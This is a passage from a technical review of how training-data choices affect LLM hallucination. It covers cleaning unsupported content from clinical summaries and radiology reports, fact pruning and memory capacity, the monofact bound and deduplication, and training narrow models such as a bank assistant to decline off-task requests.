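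Even a much longer source may not support everything in a reference summary. Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, paired doctors' accounts of hospital stays with all the earlier notes in a public database, about 29 per patient. Those notes contained only 60 percent of the medical entities (diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests) in the doctors' accounts.

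SFT trains the model to reproduce the whole reference, including parts that cannot be inferred from the source. The model can still reduce its training error on these parts by learning what such additions usually look like, much as Kang and colleagues' models learned a blind guess for unfamiliar questions.

| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| Source note | 71-year-old woman with pneumonia. Intravenous ceftriaxone, then oral amoxicillin. Breathing much improved by day 4. |
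| Original reference | You came to hospital with pneumonia. We gave you antibiotics and your breathing improved. We also raised your dose of metformin. Please take your medicines as prescribed and see Dr Larsen on Tuesday. |
| Cleaned reference | You came to hospital with pneumonia. We gave you antibiotics and your breathing improved. Please take your medicines as prescribed. |

A model trained on many references like the original learns that a summary tends to end with a change of dose and an appointment. When the next patient's note has neither, the model may invent them. But the deleted statements were probably true, and they may have been what the patient most needed to know. If anyone still had the information, adding it to the source note would have been better than deleting the statements.

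### Patient summaries before and after cleaning

Hegselmann and colleagues tested this kind of cleaning on summaries that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for patients. The source for each summary was the "brief hospital course", a section of up to 4,000 characters that describes the stay for other clinicians. Two sixth-year medical students marked every unsupported or wrong word or phrase in 100 summaries and resolved disagreements by discussion. They accepted general medical advice but otherwise treated the source as the only evidence about the patient.

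The annotation scheme has 11 labels. Nine cover unsupported conditions, procedures, medications, times, locations, numbers, names, words and other content, and two cover contradicted and incorrect facts. The students found 286 errors, an average of 2.86 per summary. The most common were unsupported words (76), such as calling a pneumonia "mild" when the note did not, followed by conditions (52) and times (35). Only 15 errors contradicted the source. The work was slow and partly a matter of judgement. Each student spent 30 hours labelling and 6 more reaching agreement. When working independently, they had agreed on an average of only 1.55 of the 2.86 errors per summary.

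The researchers then removed or replaced the errors by hand and fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B on the 100 original summaries and another on the 100 cleaned ones. They also prompted GPT-4 with five original examples, five cleaned examples or none. Each version summarised the same 20 new notes, and the students labelled the summaries without knowing which model had written them. The table gives averages per summary.

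| Model and examples | Errors | Missing key facts | Medical jargon terms | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 1.05 | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 1.68 | 96 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 151 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 165 |

Cleaning reduced Llama's errors by 40 percent without making the summaries shorter or losing more key facts, although the summaries contained more jargon. Most of the reduction came from unsupported conditions, which fell from 16 to 7 across the 20 summaries, and unsupported medications, which fell from 9 to 1. Contradictions rose from 3 to 4. These results are roughly what would be expected if Llama imitates the references it was trained on, since the original references contained many additions and few contradictions.

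Twenty summaries are a small sample, however. The number of errors varied so much between summaries that the difference of 1.05 has a standard error of about 0.7, if we treat the two sets of summaries as independent. Chance could explain a difference of that size. The evidence for GPT-4 is weaker still. It made 14 errors in total with the original examples and 8 with the cleaned ones. With no examples, it made 9 and missed the fewest key facts, so leaving out the doctors' summaries worked about as well as cleaning them.

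A later experiment on the same kind of notes supports the idea that uncleaned references do harm. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, on clinicians' references. Clinicians who did not know which model had written each summary counted 29 errors in the original model's summaries and 57 in the fine-tuned model's.

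The researchers also tried a method that does not imitate the references. A detector marks content in the model's own summary that the note does not seem to support, and the model revises those parts. These steps repeat until the detector finds nothing more, up to a fixed limit. The researchers used this method either while generating summaries or to produce DPO training data, with the revised summary as the preferred answer and the first draft as the rejected one.

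| Type of error | Untuned | SFT on clinicians' references | Detector-guided revision | DPO on the revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | 8 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unsupported procedure | 2 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Unsupported medication | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsupported time or location | 7 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Other unsupported content | 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Contradicted fact | 8 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 29 | 57 | 22 | 15 |

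All of the increase in errors after SFT came from unsupported content, which rose from 21 errors to 50. If the model summarised 20 notes, as in the earlier experiment, its 57 errors average 2.85 per summary, almost exactly the rate in the doctors' own summaries. Different people did the labelling, so some of that match may be luck.

Fine-tuning also made the summaries read better, which could mislead a developer who judged them by their prose alone. On five-point scales, clinicians' ratings rose from 4.05 to 4.53 for fluency and from 3.83 to 4.43 for coherence, but fell from 4.08 to 3.03 for consistency with the source. DPO gave the highest consistency rating, 4.40, and also raised relevance from 3.23 to 3.90. Its benefit varied by model. Errors, counted by a single clinician, fell from 26 to 13 in Llama 3.2 3B but only from 15 to 13 in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

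Kuthpadi Seethakantha and colleagues did not fine-tune on cleaned references, so their experiment cannot show how many of the 57 errors cleaning would have prevented. The error counts also do not adjust for how much each summary covers. GPT-5, prompted without examples, made 36 errors, more than the untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, but clinicians rated GPT-5's summaries much higher for relevance.

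### Dropping examples or rewriting them

The two students took about 15 minutes to label each summary. At that rate, one person would need more than 11,000 hours to label 45,000 examples, so large datasets need automatic methods. GPT-4 was not a good substitute for human labelling in 2024. With the best prompt that Hegselmann and colleagues found, it detected about 21 percent of the errors in the doctor-written summaries, and only 20 percent of the passages it flagged were errors.

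It takes less work to delete any example whose reference has too much unsupported content. This works well when most references are clean. Adams and colleagues cite three large collections of news articles in which removing references with unsupported entities left 66, 92 and 99 percent of the examples. But in their own hospital data, fewer than 2,000 references had no unsupported entities, and the problem was spread fairly evenly over the rest, so there was no obvious cutoff. Even a filter that allowed up to 10 percent of the entities to be unsupported reduced 45,000 training examples to about 6,000.

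They therefore rewrote the unsupported sentences. First they matched each reference sentence with a few sentences from the notes. They classified it as supported if all its entities were in the notes and its meaning was close to the matched sentences. About 41 percent of the sentences passed. One model then corrupted the supported sentences by swapping in other medical entities and by deleting phrases and replacing them. A second model learned to restore the original sentence from the corrupted version and the matching notes. They then ran this second model on the real unsupported sentences, produced ten candidates for each and kept the one with the best score.

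The table compares summarisation models trained on the different versions. Entity recall is the share of supported entities in the doctor's account that appear in the generated summary.

| Training references | Examples | Unsupported entities in output (%) | Sentences the notes imply (%) | Entity recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45,000 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| Filtered | 6,000 | 18.4 | 61.6 | 46.9 |
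| Original, but no training on unsupported entities | 45,000 | 33.8 | 55.0 | 47.7 |
| Unsupported sentences replaced with source sentences | 45,000 | 5.4 | 78.6 | 52.4 |
| Rewritten, staying close to the source | 45,000 | 3.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Rewritten more freely | 45,000 | 5.6 | 76.3 | 57.1 |

Filtering halved the share of unsupported entities but slightly lowered recall. Rewriting reduced that share far more and raised recall. Skipping the unsupported entities during training while keeping the sentences around them helped little.

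A clinician who rated ten summaries from each of three models also preferred rewriting on most measures. Consistency was 1.5 out of 5 with the original references, 3.2 with the filtered ones and 3.5 with the freer rewrites. Filtering lowered fluency from 3.9 to 3.3, probably because so few examples remained, while rewriting kept it about the same, at 4.0. But rewriting lowered coherence from 3.5 to 2.7. The method edits one sentence at a time, so the rewritten reference may no longer follow the usual order of problem, diagnosis and treatment.

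Automatic rewriting can also introduce errors. In one example from the paper, a reference sentence describes a patient receiving two cough medicines that are not in her notes. The rewrite removes both but adds that she was on BiPAP, a breathing-support machine, when she arrived on the ward. According to the matching note, she had come off BiPAP before the transfer. The new sentence seems to contradict the notes, but a check that only compares entities would miss this because every entity in the sentence appears in the notes.

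Deleting bad examples can work when they are a small, identifiable part of the data. In *Listen to the Context*, Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) studied ClimateGPT 7B, a model that answers questions about climate change with the help of retrieved passages. The passages supported only 30 percent of the model's claims when they were in its prompt and 25 percent when they were not, so the model was barely using them.

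The researchers traced this to fine-tuning examples meant to teach models to use passages. Non-expert annotators had written answers and listed the web pages they relied on, and a program later chose extracts from some of those pages. For open-ended questions, the extracts supported only 43 percent of the claims in the answers. In examples from expert annotators, the passages supported just 52 percent of the claims, because the experts had supplied passages only for their most important claims.

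Thulke and colleagues removed all of the more than 3,300 non-expert examples, about 4 percent of the fine-tuning data, and retrained the model. The share of supported claims rose to 57 percent. Answers were only slightly shorter, falling from 21.1 claims to 19.2, so the number of supported claims per answer rose from about 6 to 11. On a second set of climate questions, the share of supported claims rose from 44 to 58 percent.

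The deletion removed more than unsupported claims. About 1,000 of the deleted examples were tasks such as summarising a supplied text, and 91 percent of the claims in their answers had support. Similar examples elsewhere in the data were useful, since removing those as well lowered the model's score from 57 to 49 percent. The deleted group also contained irrelevant passages, which the developers had added to teach the model to ignore poor search results. Training on these may have taught it to ignore good passages too, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of the unsupported claims.

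The percentages are uncertain because the automatic judge is strict. On a separate set of climate claims paired with evidence, it labelled as supported only 20.6 percent of the pairs that human annotators considered supported. The share of answers with no unsupported content also rose sharply when measured with a different detector, from 6 to 34 percent. Thulke and colleagues did not measure helpfulness, and they note that an unsupported detail, such as the year of an event, can be useful to readers. They suggest searching for passages that support each claim and adding those to the training data, instead of deleting such examples.

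### References to scans the model cannot see

Chest X-ray reports contain an unusually regular kind of unsupported content, comparisons with earlier scans. Radiologists write that a shadow has grown or that the heart is "unchanged", but the model usually receives only the current image. Models trained on these reports therefore describe changes since earlier scans that may not exist. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, found words that often signal such comparisons in about 76 percent of some 227,000 reports.

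Researchers trained a small language model on hand-edited radiology reports to label each word "keep" or "remove", then deleted the words marked for removal. This eliminated 68 percent of the words that signal a comparison with an earlier scan, but deletion does not always leave a usable sentence. "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours are unchanged" became "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." Other sentences are hard to repair. "Heart size is stable" does not show whether the heart is a normal size, so an editor has to find that out elsewhere or lose the information.

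Ramesh and colleagues used the edited reports in a system that selects existing reports or sentences to match a new image. Its output became slightly more similar to reports that medical experts had edited to remove comparisons; the best score on one similarity measure rose from 0.229 to 0.235. Cleaning affects such a system directly because the system cannot output a sentence that has been removed from its collection.

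A model that writes its own sentences is harder to change by editing its training data. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to edit 19,806 training reports line by line. GPT-4 kept lines that made no comparison with earlier scans, deleted lines that only made comparisons, and rewrote the rest, so that "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". Fine-tuning on the edited reports barely helped. The average number of lines referring to earlier scans fell from 1.34 to 1.28 per report, but the share of reports with at least one such line rose from 52 to 56 percent. DPO on pairs of edited and original reports reduced the average to between 0.28 and 0.42 lines.

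The researchers' conclusion that better data alone cannot solve the problem rests on data that still contained many references to earlier scans. GPT-4 removed only about 60 percent of these references, and the team had deliberately chosen reports that had many of them. They estimate that 23,169 such lines remained, or about 1.2 per report. The model was already producing only 1.34 per report, so even perfect imitation of the edited reports would have changed little. DPO is less affected by incomplete editing because it trains on the difference between two versions of a report, and a reference that GPT-4 missed appears in both.

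Fine-tuning on the edited reports improved the model's accuracy on automatic clinical measures, while DPO left it roughly unchanged. The DPO version with the fewest references to earlier scans gave edited lines twice the weight of unedited ones. A radiologist or radiology resident checked 33 of its reports and found clinically significant errors in 85 percent, compared with 64 percent before DPO. With equal weights, the share of reports with such errors stayed at 64 percent, and the checkers counted 0.52 lines per report that referred to earlier scans, down from 0.97.

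## How many facts a model is taught and how often each is repeated

The filters described so far remove text with some fault, such as a claim that the base model cannot recall or that the source does not support. Removing facts without such faults may also help, because a model can store only limited information and may never learn a fact that is too rare in its training data. Most of the evidence comes from small models, many of them trained from scratch on invented facts, so it applies more directly to pretraining than to SFT.

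### A memory of 160 bits

Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely answers, and a choice among ten takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. *How much can language models memorize?* puts the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 110 million parameters could therefore store about 220 to 400 million bits.

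What happens when the facts exceed the capacity is easier to see with a tiny memory. Suppose a company gives each customer a random one-digit code, and a model has 160 bits in which to store the codes. One dataset lists 50 customers, and another lists 500, including the same 50. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, derive the lowest possible error for such cases. With *B* bits, *M* facts and *K* possible answers, perfect recall needs at least log₂ *K* bits per fact. If *B* / *M* is smaller than that, the lowest possible error *D* is the solution of

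log₂ *K* − *h*(*D*) − *D* log₂(*K* − 1) = *B* / *M*

where *h*(*D*) = −*D* log₂ *D* − (1 − *D*) log₂(1 − *D*). The 160 bits are enough to store about 48 codes perfectly. With 50 codes the model has 3.2 bits for each, and its error can be as low as 1.1 percent. With 500 codes it has 0.32 bits for each, and no method of storage can bring the error below 65.3 percent. Pure guessing would be wrong 90 percent of the time.

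The smaller dataset looks far better only when the test leaves out the 450 customers it doesn't cover. The table shows the best possible results when the test covers all 500.

| Training data and behaviour | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 codes | 173 | 327 | 0 |
| 50 codes, guesses the rest | 94 | 406 | 0 |
| 50 codes, declines the rest | 49 | 1 | 450 |

Pruning makes the model worse if it has to answer every question, because an ideal learner does better by storing all the codes imprecisely than by storing a few exactly. Pruning reduces the number of wrong answers only if the model also declines to answer questions about customers missing from its training data.

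Wang and colleagues argue that limited memory alone does not make extra data harmful, since an ideal learner could ignore whatever it had no room for. Pruning can therefore help a model recall more facts only if ordinary training uses the model's capacity badly.

The example also assumes that the codes are unrelated. If one fact determines the answers to ten questions, the model needs to store only that fact. With the same 160 bits, a model would answer 2,500 questions based on 250 such facts with an error of 53 percent, compared with 79 percent for 2,000 unrelated facts. Counting the statements in a dataset can therefore overstate how much a model has to memorise.

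An SFT dataset alone is unlikely to fill a model's capacity. A million facts that each pick one of 200 countries contain about 7.6 million bits, plus whatever the model needs to tell the subjects apart, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters could hold about 3 billion bits. But pretraining may have left little of that capacity free, and some fine-tuning methods restrict it further. LoRA leaves the original parameters fixed and trains only a small set of added ones. Wang and colleagues used it to teach Qwen 3 (8B) invented facts, each linking a random name to one of ten labels. As the number of facts grew, the model made more errors on facts it had trained on, though a larger set of added parameters delayed the decline. A 32-billion-parameter model began to fail on rephrased questions at a smaller number of facts than on questions in the original wording.

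### Pruning by training loss

*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that whenever the facts in the training data contain more information than a model can hold, ordinary training leaves the model's accuracy below what its capacity would allow. The shortfall is worse when a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. A likely reason is that the common facts keep taking up training time after the model has learned them, while the rare ones use some capacity without being learned reliably.

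*Cram Less to Fit More* proposes selecting training data using only the training loss, the model's prediction error on the text, to limit the number of facts and even out how often each one appears. According to the paper's plain-language summary, the method skips facts that take up space but can't be learned and puts more emphasis on rarer facts that the model can learn. It doesn't require a fact-checker or questioning the model, so it should need much less compute than the claim-removal methods, but it can't distinguish true facts from false ones.

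An idealised example shows both parts of the selection. Suppose a dataset has 270 sentences. One fact appears in 90 of them, nine facts appear in 10 each, and 90 facts appear once each. If the model has room for only 30 facts, the selection might keep the ten common facts and 20 of the rare ones, and show the model each one nine times. The model still trains on 270 sentences, but has 30 facts to learn instead of 100.

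On partly synthetic data, the selection raised accuracy to the capacity limit. Ye and colleagues also pretrained GPT-2 Small, a 110-million-parameter model, on a version of Wikipedia with labelled facts about people, places and other entities. With selection, it memorised 1.3 times as many of these facts as with standard training, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full dataset. When both models were trained on the full dataset, the larger one apparently memorised only about 1.3 times as many facts as the smaller one, despite having more than ten times the parameters. Something other than capacity probably limited the larger model, such as how often it saw each fact.

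These results measure how much a model memorised during pretraining, not how often it hallucinates after fine-tuning. They also don't cover what the model does when a user asks about a discarded fact. It has nothing to recall, so it may guess or decline, as in the last two rows of the table, depending largely on later training. Discarding a fact from pretraining could also create a new problem for SFT, because the fact will be unknown to the base model if it appears in the instruction data.

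Capacity may matter less for the largest models, so they may not need facts deleted from their training data to make room for others. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), from researchers at Google, reports that frontier models have stored nearly all the facts it tested but still often fail to recall them. Extra reasoning before answering helps them recall some of those facts.

### Facts too rare to be worth learning

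A model can also fail to learn facts that it has room for. Most pretraining text comes from the web, and only a small share from sources dense with facts, such as Wikipedia. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, imitated this by mixing invented biographies with web text. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30 percent or less of the training text. At 40 percent, its accuracy jumped to about 80 percent. With the biographies at 20 percent, accuracy stayed near zero even when the researchers trained the model four times as long, repeating each biography hundreds of times or more.

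Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who chooses whatever is worth most for the space it takes up. Storing one more bit about a biography lowers the average prediction error in proportion to how often that biography appears in the mixture. Storing one more bit about web text lowers the error by an amount that shrinks as the model learns more. As long as the web text offers the larger saving, an ideal learner spends nothing on the biographies. If the error on web text falls with model size *M* as *M*^(−α), a fact has to appear with a frequency of at least

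*f* ∝ 1 / *M*^(α + 1)

before it is worth learning. From the error on web text, Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.283, and in their experiments they measured 1.152. At the measured rate, a model with ten times as many parameters would learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, found something compatible with this in a comparison of existing designs: most models did about equally well on frequent facts, and they differed mainly on rare ones.

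Because of this threshold, randomly deleting facts can increase the number a model learns. If the biographies' share of the training text stays fixed, deleting some of them makes the rest appear more often. The model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from the full set, but its accuracy was 23.5 percent when Gu and colleagues kept a random 25 percent of the biographies, 37.5 percent when they kept 50 percent, and 39.8 percent when they kept 56.25 percent. These accuracies appear to be shares of the full set, which would mean that the model trained on a quarter of the biographies learned nearly all of that quarter.

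When they kept 62.5 percent of the biographies, accuracy fell back to almost zero. Each remaining biography was then 1.6 times as frequent as in the full set, compared with 1.8 times when they kept 56.25 percent, and that small difference determined whether the model learned them. The right amount to delete also depends on the model's size, so a developer who tunes a filter on a small model could delete facts that a larger one would have learned without any pruning.

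Wikipedia biographies gave a similar result. Keeping only half of them quadrupled the number of people whose birth dates the model could recall. But keeping them all and adding short restatements, with just a name, a birth date and an occupation, increased that number by up to 20 times. Gu and colleagues counted only correct answers, so neither result shows how the number of false ones changed.

### Why facts seen once lead to false ones

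Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that a language model which matches its training distribution well must sometimes state falsehoods, even if every training example is true. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody could work out from other facts. Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, give it in this form:

hallucination rate ≥ *MF* − Mis(*g*, *p*) − 3*e*^(−*m*) / δ − √(6 ln(6 / δ) / *n*)

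In words, the share of generated statements that are false is at least the monofact rate minus both the model's miscalibration and two terms that are usually small. The monofact rate *MF* is the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the data. Mis(*g*, *p*) measures how far the model's probabilities *g* depart from the true frequencies *p*. To calculate it, one groups statements that the model gives similar probabilities, spreads each group's true probability evenly over its members, and takes half the total difference from *g*. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ for *n* training examples, and *m* reflects how few of the plausible statements are true.

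Miao and Kearns call the last two terms negligible for realistic amounts of data. At 95 percent confidence, however, the final term is about 5 percentage points for 10,000 examples and about half a point for a million.

The reasoning starts from the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the items seen once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. In the example with 270 sentences, 90 facts appear once, so the monofact rate is one third. If the sentences were a random sample, the next one would have about a one-in-three chance of stating a fact that is not in the dataset. A well-calibrated model therefore gives about a third of its probability to statements that are not in the dataset. Nearly all of those statements are false, and the model has no way to distinguish the true ones, so about a third of what it generates will be false.

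A model can avoid the bound by being badly calibrated. For example, a model that only ever repeats one true sentence never hallucinates, but it gives that sentence far too much probability. The theorem sets a minimum hallucination rate and does not predict the actual rate. Reducing the monofact rate or increasing miscalibration lowers the minimum, but a model miscalibrated in favour of false statements can hallucinate more.

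### Repeating a few examples

Miao and Kearns first tested the theorem with bigram models, which generate each item from only the one before it. Each training example was a list from the film database IMDb, giving an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. These models hallucinate by joining parts of different lists, such as one film with another's director or year. Miao and Kearns varied how often each list appeared but always drew 10,000 training examples. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The hallucination rate stayed well below the monofact rate because miscalibration also rose.

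When the number of examples is fixed, a set with fewer monofacts also has fewer distinct facts. The bigram results therefore don't separate the benefit of repetition from the benefit of having less to learn. With fewer lists, there are also fewer wrong ways to combine them.

They then held the training data fixed and gave some randomly chosen examples extra weight, which makes the model overconfident about them. Counting about 6 percent of the examples one extra time halved the bigram model's hallucinations in some cases. To test neural networks, they fine-tuned four older models on invented biographies with a monofact rate of 27.65 percent. In T5-Small, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut the hallucination rate by about 40 percent. Accuracy on direct questions about the biographies stayed roughly flat, whereas ordinary training would have continued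 to improve it slowly.

The headline figure depends on the type of model. T5 has one component that processes the input and another that generates the output, while GPT-2 has a single component that predicts the next token. In the two GPT-2 models, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, repeating them at the start reduced it by 8 to 10 percent, and doing both had little or no effect. Most current language models share GPT-2's single-component design, so the GPT-2 result is probably the better guide for developers working with them.

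Miao and Kearns say that the repetition significantly reduced hallucination in 6 of the 8 configurations they tried. However, the significance test they describe in detail compares the distribution of miscalibration before and after the repetition. It shows that the repetition changed the model's confidence, but not that the model made fewer false statements.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) later ran nearly the same bigram experiment in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* and found a weaker effect. They used invented facts about people, foods and places, and repeated the chosen examples ten times. Hallucination fell modestly, and repeating more examples did not always reduce it further. The effect may have been weaker partly because their training set had only 200 examples.

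Even where repetition reduces hallucination, the model may not know any more than before. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text the model wrote freely, and they warn that the model may come to favour the repeated facts. A model that keeps writing about the same few hundred biographies would make fewer false statements, much as a model that refuses difficult questions gets a better FActScore. Accuracy on direct questions stayed steady, which fits this explanation.

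Repetition could also make a model lose older knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues found that this happens as a model learns unknown facts, and the invented biographies were unknown to all four models. Repeating them should speed up that learning. Miao and Kearns checked only the models' output about the invented people, so their results would not show any loss of older knowledge, for example through interference between similar names.

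### The conflict with removing duplicates

Developers routinely remove duplicates from training data to save computing time and to stop models from memorising passages instead of learning general patterns. Miao and Kearns argue that their results challenge the blanket use of this practice. In the example with 270 sentences, removing every repeat leaves 100 sentences, one for each fact, and raises the monofact rate from 33 to 100 percent.

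The theorem does not imply that hallucination would rise by the same amount, because it assumes that the training examples are a random sample from the distribution the model is supposed to match, and a dataset without duplicates no longer is one. The experiments don't settle the matter either. The dataset most like a deduplicated one had a monofact rate of 99.8 percent, but it also contained more distinct facts than the others, whereas removing duplicates leaves that number unchanged. A direct test would train one model on a dataset and another on the same dataset without its duplicates, then compare their false statements. Miao and Kearns also acknowledge that heavy repetition might damage skills that depend on rules, such as arithmetic.

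The effect of removing duplicates depends on what counts as a duplicate. *Synthetic continued pretraining* reports that a model needs hundreds to thousands of differently worded statements of a fact to learn it. A filter that removes only exact copies keeps those statements, but one that removes passages with similar meanings could delete many of them. Removing copied pages while keeping independent accounts of the same fact would be a sensible compromise. The success of Gu and colleagues' short restatements gives this approach some support, but whether it reduces hallucination is still unknown.

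Miao and Kearns reduced hallucination by using skewed data in which some facts appear many times, while Ye and colleagues found that skew lowers the number of facts a model can recall. These results are compatible, because a model can recall fewer facts overall and still write fewer false statements if it mostly repeats the common ones. Both results would support choosing the 30 facts shown nine times each, a selection with no monofacts and no skew, although it leaves out the other 70 facts.

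The conflict is sharpest for developers who train on private records. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model, usually by adding noise during training. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining data was collected. On articles about AI, ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's FActScore from 32.9 to 37.7. Under the stricter of two privacy settings, the score after fine-tuning was 31.6, and the drop from 32.9 is small enough to be chance.

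In a separate experiment with invented facts, GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass through the data after 15 passes of ordinary training. Under moderate privacy noise it needed 60 appearances per pass, and under stronger noise it did not learn even those facts. These thresholds are rough because there were only five facts at each frequency. Still, a hospital that removes duplicates from its records and then trains with strong privacy protection should not expect the model to learn a fact that appears in only one record. The protection is meant to prevent such learning, but the model may still give a false answer when asked about the fact.

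## Keeping a narrow model to its task

A model may answer questions about a fact, or a whole subject, that it never learned. A bank may fine-tune its assistant only on banking questions in the hope that it will decline all others. Whether the assistant declines a physics question depends on whether it can answer the question and, separately, on whether it has learned to decline such questions.

A few thousand banking examples are very unlikely to remove the physics that the base model learned during pretraining. Nor do they teach the model to decline. For prompts *xᵢ* with answers *yᵢ*, SFT looks for the parameters that minimise

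*L* = −Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

and every prompt in the sum is about banking. Imagine two models that give the same probabilities to all the banking answers, except that one of them declines physics questions and the other answers them. They have the same training error, so nothing in the data favours the model that declines. What the finished model does with a physics question depends on its earlier training and on how far the habit of answering spreads. Since every example shows a question being answered, the habit that spreads is more likely to be answering.

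Including requests for poems paired with refusals in the dataset trains the model to refuse such requests, whereas deleting poems only stops the training from rewarding poetry.

### Training with rejected requests

Yunis and colleagues compared several ways of giving a model that reason. They used instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, IBM's Granite 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which already answer general requests. Most of their tasks came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. They sorted these tasks into eight categories, such as judging whether a film review is positive, summarising articles, writing stories and working out the result of a described function. They also added school maths problems from GSM8k and general requests from Alpaca.

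Each experiment used a chosen set of categories that the model should accept, and training usually used 2,048 on-task and 2,048 off-task requests. SFT trained the model to give the proper answer to on-task requests and to answer "I cannot answer that." to every off-task request. DPO used the same two answers as a pair, preferring the proper answer for on-task requests and the refusal for off-task ones. The simplest method was a system prompt, a standing instruction to do only the named task and refuse anything else. All the other methods also included this prompt.

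Circuit Breakers, a method that other researchers had developed to block dangerous answers, changes how the model represents a request internally. Let rep(*x*) be the original model's activations for request *x* at certain layers, and rep′(*x*) the activations of the model in training. The method minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

on-task error = ‖rep(*x*) − rep′(*x*)‖²

off-task error = max(0, cos(rep(*x*), rep′(*x*)))

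Minimizing the on-task error preserves how the model handles permitted requests. The off-task error reaches zero when the old and new activations are at right angles, and by then the model usually can't produce a sensible answer. Yunis and colleagues also tried applying Circuit Breakers after SFT. Separately, they tried a probe, a small classifier that reads the unchanged model's activations and allows or blocks each request.

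The researchers tested each model on 256 unseen requests per category. A program counted a reply as a refusal if a word like "cannot" or "sorry" appeared in its first 30 characters. Circuit Breakers often makes a model repeat one token, so for this method the program also counted repetition as a refusal. The program misclassified one of the 90 replies that the researchers checked by hand. Repeated tokens are not a polite refusal to a customer, so a developer would have to detect such output and replace it.

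None of the models in the study was trained only on on-task examples. The study's one comparison without off-task examples is the system prompt, which involves no training. It therefore does not test the bank's plan, and direct evidence on that plan is missing.

### How varied the refusals need to be

The table shows results for Mistral 7B in two experiments. In the "language" experiment, the model had to accept six categories of language task, and its off-task training examples came from only two others, GSM8k and the described functions. In the "maths" experiment, the model had to accept those two mathematical categories and was trained to refuse the six language ones. "New off-task" requests come from categories absent from training, which by elimination were question answering and Alpaca in both experiments. Quality is a rough score from 0 to 1, based on accuracy or on overlap with a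 reference answer.

| Method | Language: quality | Language: on-task refused (%) | Language: new off-task refused (%) | Maths: quality | Maths: on-task refused (%) | Maths: new off-task refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 0.25 | 10 | 42 | 0.15 | 16 | 28 |
| SFT | 0.46 | 1 | 28 | 0.26 | 0 | 52 |
| DPO | 0.21 | 1 | 54 | 0.23 | 1 | 78 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.25 | 10 | 79 | 0.14 | 16 | 96 |
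| SFT, then Circuit Breakers | 0.46 | 7 | 54 | 0.27 | 26 | 64 |
| Probe | – | 19 | 91 | – | 4 | 93 |

With every training method, the model refused at least 95 percent of off-task requests from the categories it had trained on, but it did much worse on new categories. In the language experiment, the model trained with SFT refused 28 percent of new off-task requests, while the same model with a system prompt and no training refused 42 percent. The trained model seems to have learned to refuse maths and answer the rest. The difference could be due to chance, given the reported spread (±16 and ±11 points), and a model that is supposed to write stories can reasonably accept some Alpaca requests. Still, this experiment is the study's closest match to the bank's plan, with thousands of answered examples and very little variety among the refusals, and its results don't support the idea that narrow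 training makes a model decline other work.

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals from six categories, the model refused 52 percent of new off-task requests. The permitted tasks had also changed, so the variety of refusals may not explain the whole improvement.

Yunis and colleagues tested variety more directly by adding off-task categories while keeping the permitted task and the total number of examples fixed. Their main result was that Circuit Breakers refused new off-task requests more reliably than SFT when the refusals came from few categories, but SFT became much stronger as they added categories. They plot these results without listing the values, so the size of the change is hard to state. The pattern was less consistent with other permitted tasks. When the task was summarisation, DPO and the probe also did well with few refusal categories.

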